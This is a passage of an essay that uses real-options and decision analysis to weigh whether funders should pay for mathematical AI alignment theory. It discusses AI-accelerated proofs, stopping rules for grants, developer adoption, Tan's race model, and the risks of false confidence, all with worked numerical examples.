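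Faster proofs can still help people choose between definitions. Theorists test a definition by working out what follows from it, and reject it if it permits clearly unsafe behaviour. If an AI system can find such a counterexample in an afternoon instead of six months, people can try many more definitions before the deadline. Willison (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects a similar division of labour, with people doing the creative parts of large projects and AI systems doing most of the technical work.

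The value of starting early depends heavily on how much of the work AI systems can speed up. Suppose that four of the 22 years are spent choosing definitions, which only people can do and which must come before the proofs. If people start now, they finish the definitions in year 4, which leaves one year for 18 years' worth of proofs. The theory is then ready in time if AI systems work at least 18 times as fast as people. If nobody starts before the handoff, the definitions alone take until year 7, which is too late however fast the AI systems work.

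With the same uncertainty about the speed-up as before, starting now is worth about 0.89 if AI systems become excellent at proofs but remain poor at choosing what to prove, compared with 0.08 if they could speed up everything. In the first case, the funder should spend the early money on definitions and leave long proofs for later. The extra value of starting now disappears if AI systems also learn to choose definitions.

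Fast proofs may also be hard to use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of the October papers unintelligible, although it concerned one of his favourite problems. Developers who cannot follow a theory will struggle to tell whether its assumptions hold for their systems, so even a finished theory may not be ready to exercise.

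OpenAI has also not yet released its model, so outside theorists cannot use it for their own research agendas. This supports the views of Teixeira and Ruthenis over Wentworth's on who will direct the research, although OpenAI says it is working on a release.

### Help for work on current systems

Unfinished theory can have other uses even without a handoff. David Manheim, who strongly agreed with Vladimir_Nesov's post, thinks people undervalue such research because they treat the outcome they consider most likely as certain. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive long after early general AI, and that aligning the early systems might not solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. In the option model, a solution for early systems would then move the deadline for deeper theory, which would still be needed.

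Defenders of mathematical alignment research, including Manheim, also argue that it helps people who work on current systems. Many machine learning experiments investigate problems that theorists described years earlier, and arguments from that theory have influenced policy. Theory is also cheaper than experiments that need a lot of computing power, and mathematicians who are good at it may not be as good at training neural networks.

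These benefits can arrive before the theory is finished. With a median deadline of five years, the ten-year theory in the worked example has a net value of −0.40, so by-products worth 0.40 would offset the loss. They would be worth more if they came early and improved many later experiments.

Estimating rare failures may be an example. Chen and colleagues note that automated researchers have nothing to improve when a failure is too rare to show up in tests, and they list research on better estimates of very small risks among the possible fixes. The Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic explanations has the same aim, so progress on it could give automated researchers a new target long before the full theory is ready. So far, however, a standard statistical technique has outperformed the methods closest to that theory.

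It is hard to say how much theory has helped overall. Many ideas in machine learning safety resemble earlier theoretical ones, but experimenters might have found the same problems once they had capable models to study. A funder who counts on by-products should ask which current experiment would change if the theory made progress. Some theorists also worry that work on planning and decision-making could help people build more capable AI, which would bring the deadline closer.

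### Evidence on how hard alignment is

Work on a theory can also show how difficult the problem is, even if the theory fails. One measure of the difficulty is how many times longer it would take to build general AI if nobody built it until they were at least 95 percent confident that it was safe. Researchers' views imply values from about 1, meaning hardly any delay, to 2 or more.

If alignment is easy, companies can probably solve it as they go, and the main task is to make sure that they do. If alignment would take decades longer than building the AI itself, no research programme can meet a close deadline, and an international agreement to stop AI development may be the only safe policy. Discovering that alignment is hard may be easier than solving it, because theorists can turn informal arguments for its difficulty into precise claims and test some of them on existing systems.

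A funder learns little about how hard alignment is from an ordinary failure. In the worked example, the theory succeeds with probability 0.1. Suppose this is the average of 0.15 if alignment is easy and 0.05 if it is hard, with the funder considering the two cases equally likely. After a failure, the funder should raise the probability that alignment is hard only from 50 to 53 percent, because most theories fail in either case.

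The early stages can be more informative. In the two-stage version, the first stage has a 0.25 probability of being promising. If that probability is 0.4 when alignment is easy and 0.1 when it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely, then the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50 to 60 percent after a disappointing first stage and falls to 20 percent after a promising one. Paying for the first stage could therefore help a funder choose between technical research and policy work, even if nobody finishes the theory.

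MIRI's move from theory to policy is useful but weak evidence that alignment is difficult. Outsiders who doubted MIRI's approach could just as reasonably conclude that it chose the wrong theory to work on.

A proof that no system can have a certain set of safety properties would be stronger evidence, since others could check it. It would also help governments, which have to persuade each other before they can agree on a halt. But critics could accept the proof and still reject its definitions, for example by arguing that a weaker form of safety would be good enough in practice.

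## Which assumptions of the option model fail for alignment theory?

The calculations so far treat alignment theory much like an option on a share, so they carry over several assumptions from financial markets. Five of these are doubtful for alignment theory. The examples below show how much each one matters, using the earlier case of a ten-year theory with a 20-year median deadline, which had a net value of +0.70. All numbers are still invented.

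### There is no market price to copy

Traders can price a share option without knowing how likely the share is to rise. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 150 or 50 next year, and an option gives the right to buy it then for 100. The option pays either 50 or nothing. Ignoring interest, a trader can get the same payoffs by borrowing 25 and buying half a share for 50. If the share rises, the half share is worth 75, which leaves 50 after the trader repays the loan. If it falls, the half share is worth 25, all of which goes to repay the loan. The trader has put in 25 of their own money, so the option must also cost 25. At any higher price, people could sell the option, buy the half share with a loan and keep the difference.

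Someone who thinks the share has an 80 percent chance of rising expects the option to pay 40, but has no reason to pay more than 25 for it. In *Real Options*, a survey of valuation methods, Çetinkaya and Thiele (2014) call the combination of shares and borrowing a replicating portfolio. They point out that real options seldom have one, because the underlying asset rarely trades on a public exchange. Analysts often substitute a portfolio whose value moves closely with the project's, but the survey cites Henderson's finding that an imperfect substitute lowers both the option's value and the threshold for investing.

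No traded asset tracks the value of alignment theory, even imperfectly. The share prices of AI companies reflect expected profits, not the harm that a solution would prevent. If that harm were large enough, no one would survive to collect a payoff from any asset.

The best reply is that a funder can instead use decision analysis, working backwards from stated probabilities as in the worked example. This method still captures the value of stopping early, deciding late and finishing before a deadline. It also shows which beliefs would change the decision. In the example, the ten-year theory is worth its premium if the chance that it succeeds and cheaper methods fail is above 1.8 percent, and the assumed chance is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percent.

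Alignment theory has no market price to settle disagreements about its chance of success. A funder who puts that chance at 5 percent instead of 10 gets a net value of −0.15, and no trader can profit by correcting whoever is wrong. The funder also has to choose the discount rate. Çetinkaya and Thiele note that decision trees normally use one rate throughout, even though a project's riskiness changes as it proceeds. The rules for when to exercise the option require an estimate of volatility, but an alignment theory has no past prices from which to estimate it. A funder can therefore use the model to check whether its spending fits its own beliefs, but should not treat the result as a market price.

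### When any premium looks worth paying

Many people who work on AI safety think a solution could prevent human extinction. If a solution were worth 100,000 instead of 100, the ten-year theory would be worth about 2,100 for a premium of 1. It would be worth funding even if its chance of success were only 1 in 21,000. Almost any proposal would then be worth more than its premium, so comparing the two cannot help a funder choose between proposals.

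If the stakes really are that high, society should probably spend much more on AI safety in total, but that does not show which project should get the next grant. The same stakes apply to every project that might prevent the same disaster. Few people can do the work, and as Charbel-Raphaël objected, time spent on deep theory is not available for anything else.

Value per researcher-year is a more useful measure because it compares what the same people could achieve on different projects. Suppose the premium of 1 pays for 20 researcher-years of theory. An alternative project takes two years and uses four researcher-years to improve cheaper methods. If it finishes before the deadline, it lowers their chance of failure from 30 to 29.6 percent, which is worth 0.004 × 100 = 0.4. The table shows the value per researcher-year before subtracting research costs.

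| Median deadline | Ten-year theory | Two-year project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| 20 years | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| 5 years | 0.030 | 0.076 |

With a five-year median, the researchers would achieve about two and a half times as much on the two-year project. Raising the stakes a thousandfold multiplies both columns by roughly a thousand, and the theory gains an extra 25 percent because its development cost of 20 no longer matters. That gain would put the theory ahead with a 20-year median, but not with a five-year one. Halving the theory's chance of success halves its value per researcher-year however high the stakes are. Estimating each project's chances carefully is therefore more useful than arguing about how bad a disaster would be.

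The comparison also depends on who does the work. Consider a mathematician who would be only half as productive on the two-year project. With a median timeline of 20 years, they would add 0.047 per year on that project, much less than the 0.085 they would add on theory. With a five-year median, the two-year project would still be slightly better, at 0.038 per year compared with 0.030 for theory.

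A funder should also count only work that would not happen otherwise. AI companies have commercial reasons to fix faults in their own products, but less reason to pay for general theory that their rivals could use for free. If a company would have done half of the two-year project anyway, funding it is worth half as much. Both adjustments favour theory, but a funder needs evidence about particular people and projects to make them.

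### Who decides whether to use the theory?

The holder of a share option can exercise it without anyone else's consent. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, warn that a firm that makes many small investments and calls this an "options approach" may not have acquired any clear rights. A funder who pays for published theory is in that position, because AI developers decide whether to use the theory.

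If developers used a successful theory only half the times it was needed, the option's value before the premium would fall from 1.70 to 0.85, and its net value from +0.70 to −0.15. To break even, the funder needs developers to use the theory at least 59 percent of the times it is needed.

Developers have some reasons to use an alignment method that works: they would suffer in a disaster too, their customers want reliable products, and governments could require it. But commercial incentives may be too weak to make them fix even ordinary faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Safer behaviour saves those firms money, but the supplier receives only part of the gain through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little in safety.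 For example, if a safety improvement saved the firms 10 and raised the supplier's fees by 5, the supplier would not spend 6 on it.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard increases safety investment, but a very strict one lowers profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which developers' incentives could be worse.

### Why a shared disaster may not slow a race

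Tan models two rivals, such as the United States and China, that are racing to deploy an advanced AI system. The system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it creates a prize worth *V*, of which the second rival receives a share *S* and the first keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, each rival loses *D*. The first rival also pays a deployment cost *I*. Their expected payoffs are

first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

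second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a rival compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is above

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π),

however bad the disaster would be. Tan argues that the same happens with more than two rivals.

Suppose the system has a 0.8 chance of being safe, deployment costs 8, and the winner takes the whole prize. The table shows how large the prize must be to meet each of three tests.

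| Test | Disaster costs each rival 100 | Disaster costs each rival 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first is better than going second | 10 | 10 |
| The first rival expects a gain | 35 | 260 |
| The two rivals together expect a gain | 60 | 510 |

If the prize is 20 and a disaster costs each rival 100, the first to deploy expects to lose 12 and the other expects to lose 20. Each would rather go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens it by raising only the upper limit. Tan also doubts that a smaller AI accident would slow the race by itself, because raising people's estimates of a disaster's cost would not change the lower limit.

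These results depend on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other deploys. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two sides choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan also derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment, so volatility, which is central to ordinary option values, does not affect them.

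The cancellation is also incomplete when waiting makes the system safer. Suppose a finished theory would raise the chance of a safe system from 0.8 to 0.9, but while the developer applies it, a rival might deploy a system with a 0.8 chance of being safe. Suppose also that delay is the only drawback of applying the theory. Tan's payoffs then determine the highest risk of being overtaken that the developer should accept to apply it.

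| Prize | Cost of a disaster to each rival | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 44% |

Developers are less willing to wait when the prize is larger and more willing when the possible disaster is worse, so they are most likely to use theory that they can apply quickly. A funder should estimate the chance of use separately for each line of theory, and can raise that chance by paying for some of the engineering in advance.

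### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a liability that only the first to deploy pays, so it does not cancel out. If the liability for an unsafe system is twice the loss each rival would suffer in a disaster, going first becomes attractive only when deployment would benefit the two rivals combined. In the example where each rival's loss is 100, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 10 to 60.

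Nobody could collect this money after human extinction. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit it in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan acknowledges that no company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage early deployment. The scheme is more practical for disasters that people would survive.

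The deposit could also be smaller than Tan's formula implies. The formula assumes that a developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 0.2 in the example. If a developer were certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 40 would deter it just as much.

The other proposal is to share the prize. In the example, the threshold also rises to 60 if the rival that goes second receives 42 percent of the prize. If each rival would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the share must be 49 percent to reach the corresponding threshold of 510. With equal shares, neither rival gains by going first. But the loser would have to trust the winner to share the prize, and in Tan's model the winner becomes far more powerful than everyone else.

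Either policy could be a better use of money than more theory. In the running example, if the chance that developers use a successful theory rose from 50 to 80 percent, the option's value would increase by 0.51, about half the cost of the research.

### A single developer can afford to wait

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more reassuring conclusion using a model with only one decision-maker. A firm or government agency decides how long to research AGI and when to launch it. The profit it could earn by launching jumps up after breakthroughs and down after backlashes, both of which occur at unpredictable times. The best time to launch is when this profit reaches a threshold that depends on all research spending so far, including interest. As in McDonald and Siegel's rule, the threshold includes the factor β/(β − 1).

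Rivals may reduce the developer's profits, but they make no choices in this model, so the developer cannot lose a race to them. It can keep working on safety as long as the expected improvement is worth the cost. Even so, Gries and Naudé find that it may launch an imperfect and possibly unsafe prototype if it expects large enough gains afterwards.

Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI will be too expensive for most private firms, and that a dangerous race may be easier to avoid because few organisations can take part. However, they do not estimate the costs, and Tan's race needs only two participants. The worked example has a single funder, which makes it closer to Gries and Naudé's model, so it gives an upper limit on what theory is worth when competing developers control its use.

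### Can a funder stop a failing theory?

Much of the value of paying for research in stages comes from being able to stop when early results are poor. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that a series of payments is not an option unless the investor can stop. Unlike a share option, a research project often has no expiry date, and most of the information about its value comes from the researchers' own work rather than from a market price.

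Adner and Levinthal's central point is that nobody can prove such a project has failed. Missing a target shows only that the team could not reach it with the time and money it had. The team might succeed with more of both, with a different method, or in a different market. The more freely a team can change its methods and aims, the harder it is to say when the project should end, and the less the project resembles an option.

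The people involved also have different interests. An executive with many projects holds a set of options and can drop one without much loss. The manager of a single project, in Adner and Levinthal's phrase, is the option, and may lose a career if the project ends. Adner and Levinthal talked to one technology firm where people used "death row" to refer to projects that the firm had decided to end but that kept getting reprieves.

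Other evidence suggests that abandonment is uncommon. Çetinkaya and Thiele summarise interviews with finance officers about flexibility in their investment projects. Forty-nine percent of the officers said they could abandon no more than a fifth of projects, and only 5 percent said they could abandon more than four-fifths. For postponing projects, the figures were 21 and 30 percent.

Alignment theory has the same problem. A theorist who cannot prove a result can weaken the definition, add an assumption or consider a different kind of AI system, and the funder may not know enough mathematics to judge the change. An impossibility proof can sometimes settle the matter, but only for the definitions the theorists started with.

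In the two-stage version of the worked example, with five-year stages and a 20-year median deadline, the programme is worth 1.17 if the funder stops after a disappointing first stage, but only 0.79 if the funder always pays for the second. If the funder keeps renewing disappointing work for 0.6 every five years until the deadline arrives, four renewals are enough to wipe out the programme's expected value.

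### Is stopping the only kind of flexibility?

In their reply, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that firms can also change a project's size or redirect it. A project with flexible aims creates more choices later, so they find it strange to deny that it has option value. They would deny option value only to an investment that creates no future choices and gives no preferential access to opportunities.

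They add that criteria fixed at the start depend on what managers knew then, although the purpose of the project is to learn more. They compare managers to a ship's captain exploring an unknown river for gold. The captain can set a general direction and a rough time limit, but has to change the route when an island or waterfall appears.

In their reply, McGrath and colleagues attribute most failures to stop projects to poor management. They describe a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. After one of them advised the team to test its assumptions cheaply, it planned to start in small markets with technology that already worked. The company later closed the separate venture and used the project to support an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less.

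Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, reply that their critics treat stopping as a simple problem of implementation and ignore its drawbacks. An investment that gives access to a known set of later choices differs from an experiment that leads people to discover new ones. Strict stopping rules suit the known choices, but they may make a firm discard an unexpected discovery.

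A strict rule might end some promising lines of theory by mistake. In the two-stage example, if it ended more than 24 percent of them, the funder would do better to pay for the second stage every time. McGrath and colleagues are right that redirecting research can be valuable, but Adner and Levinthal have the stronger argument about valuation. A funder should not count the savings from stopping unless it has a credible way to stop.

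### Stopping rules for theory grants

Adner and Levinthal suggest milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow focus. A grant for the ten-year theory could use them as follows.

| Time | What the theorists should have | If they do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A precise definition, and an example of unsafe behaviour that it rules out | End the grant |
| 3 years | A proof for a simplified case, or a proof that the goal is impossible | End the grant |
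| 5 years | A prediction from the theory that someone has tested on a small AI system | Do not pay for the second stage |

The funder could treat a change of direction as a new proposal that must compete with others. Theorists could then follow up an unexpected discovery, but they couldn't extend a failing project just by changing its aim. An impossibility proof should count as a success, since it saves other people from trying the same thing.

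McGrath and colleagues list practices that help organisations stop projects, and several would suit theory grants. One is to have different people start and evaluate a project. Another is to make failure less threatening, for example by giving researchers six months' salary when their grant ends. Without such support, theorists have a reason to describe weak results as promising.

Milestones can also encourage theorists to choose easy problems. To prevent this, the funder and an outside mathematician could agree on which step is most likely to fail and require work on that step first. The schedule should also depend on the deadline. If the median deadline is five years away, a five-year review has an even chance of coming too late, so the funder needs decisive evidence sooner.

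### When losses exceed the premium

A funder of theory can lose more than the premium if the research does harm. Ending the grant does not limit this loss, because nobody can withdraw an idea once other people know it.

In the running example, the theory lowers the chance of the harm it is meant to prevent by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.71 = 2.1 percentage points. The funder's net gain after research and development costs is 0.70. A side effect that raised the chance of the same harm by 0.7 percentage points would cancel that gain. Even if the stakes were so large that the costs did not matter, a side effect of 2.1 percentage points would cancel the gain.

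Some theorists worry that alignment theory could speed up AI progress. If it moved the median deadline from 20 years to 19, the theory's own value would fall by only 0.03, but every other safety project would also have less time.

Better control can also lead developers to release systems they would otherwise have held back. Suppose a developer will release a system only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. If safety research lowers that chance from 12 to 9 percent, the developer will release the system, and the public will face a 9 percent risk instead of none. This is most worrying when the developer would bear only a small part of the harm, because it will then accept more risk than is good for everyone else.

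A flawed theory could do more damage by giving developers false confidence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that theorists produce a convincing but wrong result. If cheaper methods also fail, a developer spends 20 on applying the result, and half the time it releases a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back, causing an additional loss of 100. With a 20-year median deadline, the expected loss is

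0.05 × 0.3 × 0.71 × (20 + 50) = 0.74,

slightly more than the theory's net value. A convincing error would therefore need to be only about half as likely as a real success to make the research a bad investment.

False confidence could also speed up Tan's race. A developer that believes its system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the earlier race with a disaster cost of 100, a developer that thinks its system is five percentage points safer would go first for a prize of 3.75 instead of 10. If that belief comes from a flawed theory, the developer deploys sooner but no more safely, and the effect is stronger when the disaster is worse.

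Several theories can also fail together. McGrath and colleagues point out that even with financial options, an investor who holds many connected ones can lose enormous amounts, as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital did despite its expertise in option models. Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. Both fail 1 percent of the time if they are independent, but they could fail together 10 percent of the time if they depend on the same mistaken assumption.

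The best reply to these concerns is that most abstract theory is far from any training method, so it may do little to speed up AI. Whether partial safety is dangerous also depends on how AI systems fail. If failures come in degrees, even an incomplete theory may reduce the damage. The danger is greater if systems appear safe until they suddenly fail, because partial progress may remove the early failures that would have warned people.

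A funder can reduce some of these risks by asking outside critics to look for false assumptions before any developer relies on the theory. Keeping results private would make them less useful to people trying to build more capable AI, but it would also leave fewer critics to find mistakes.
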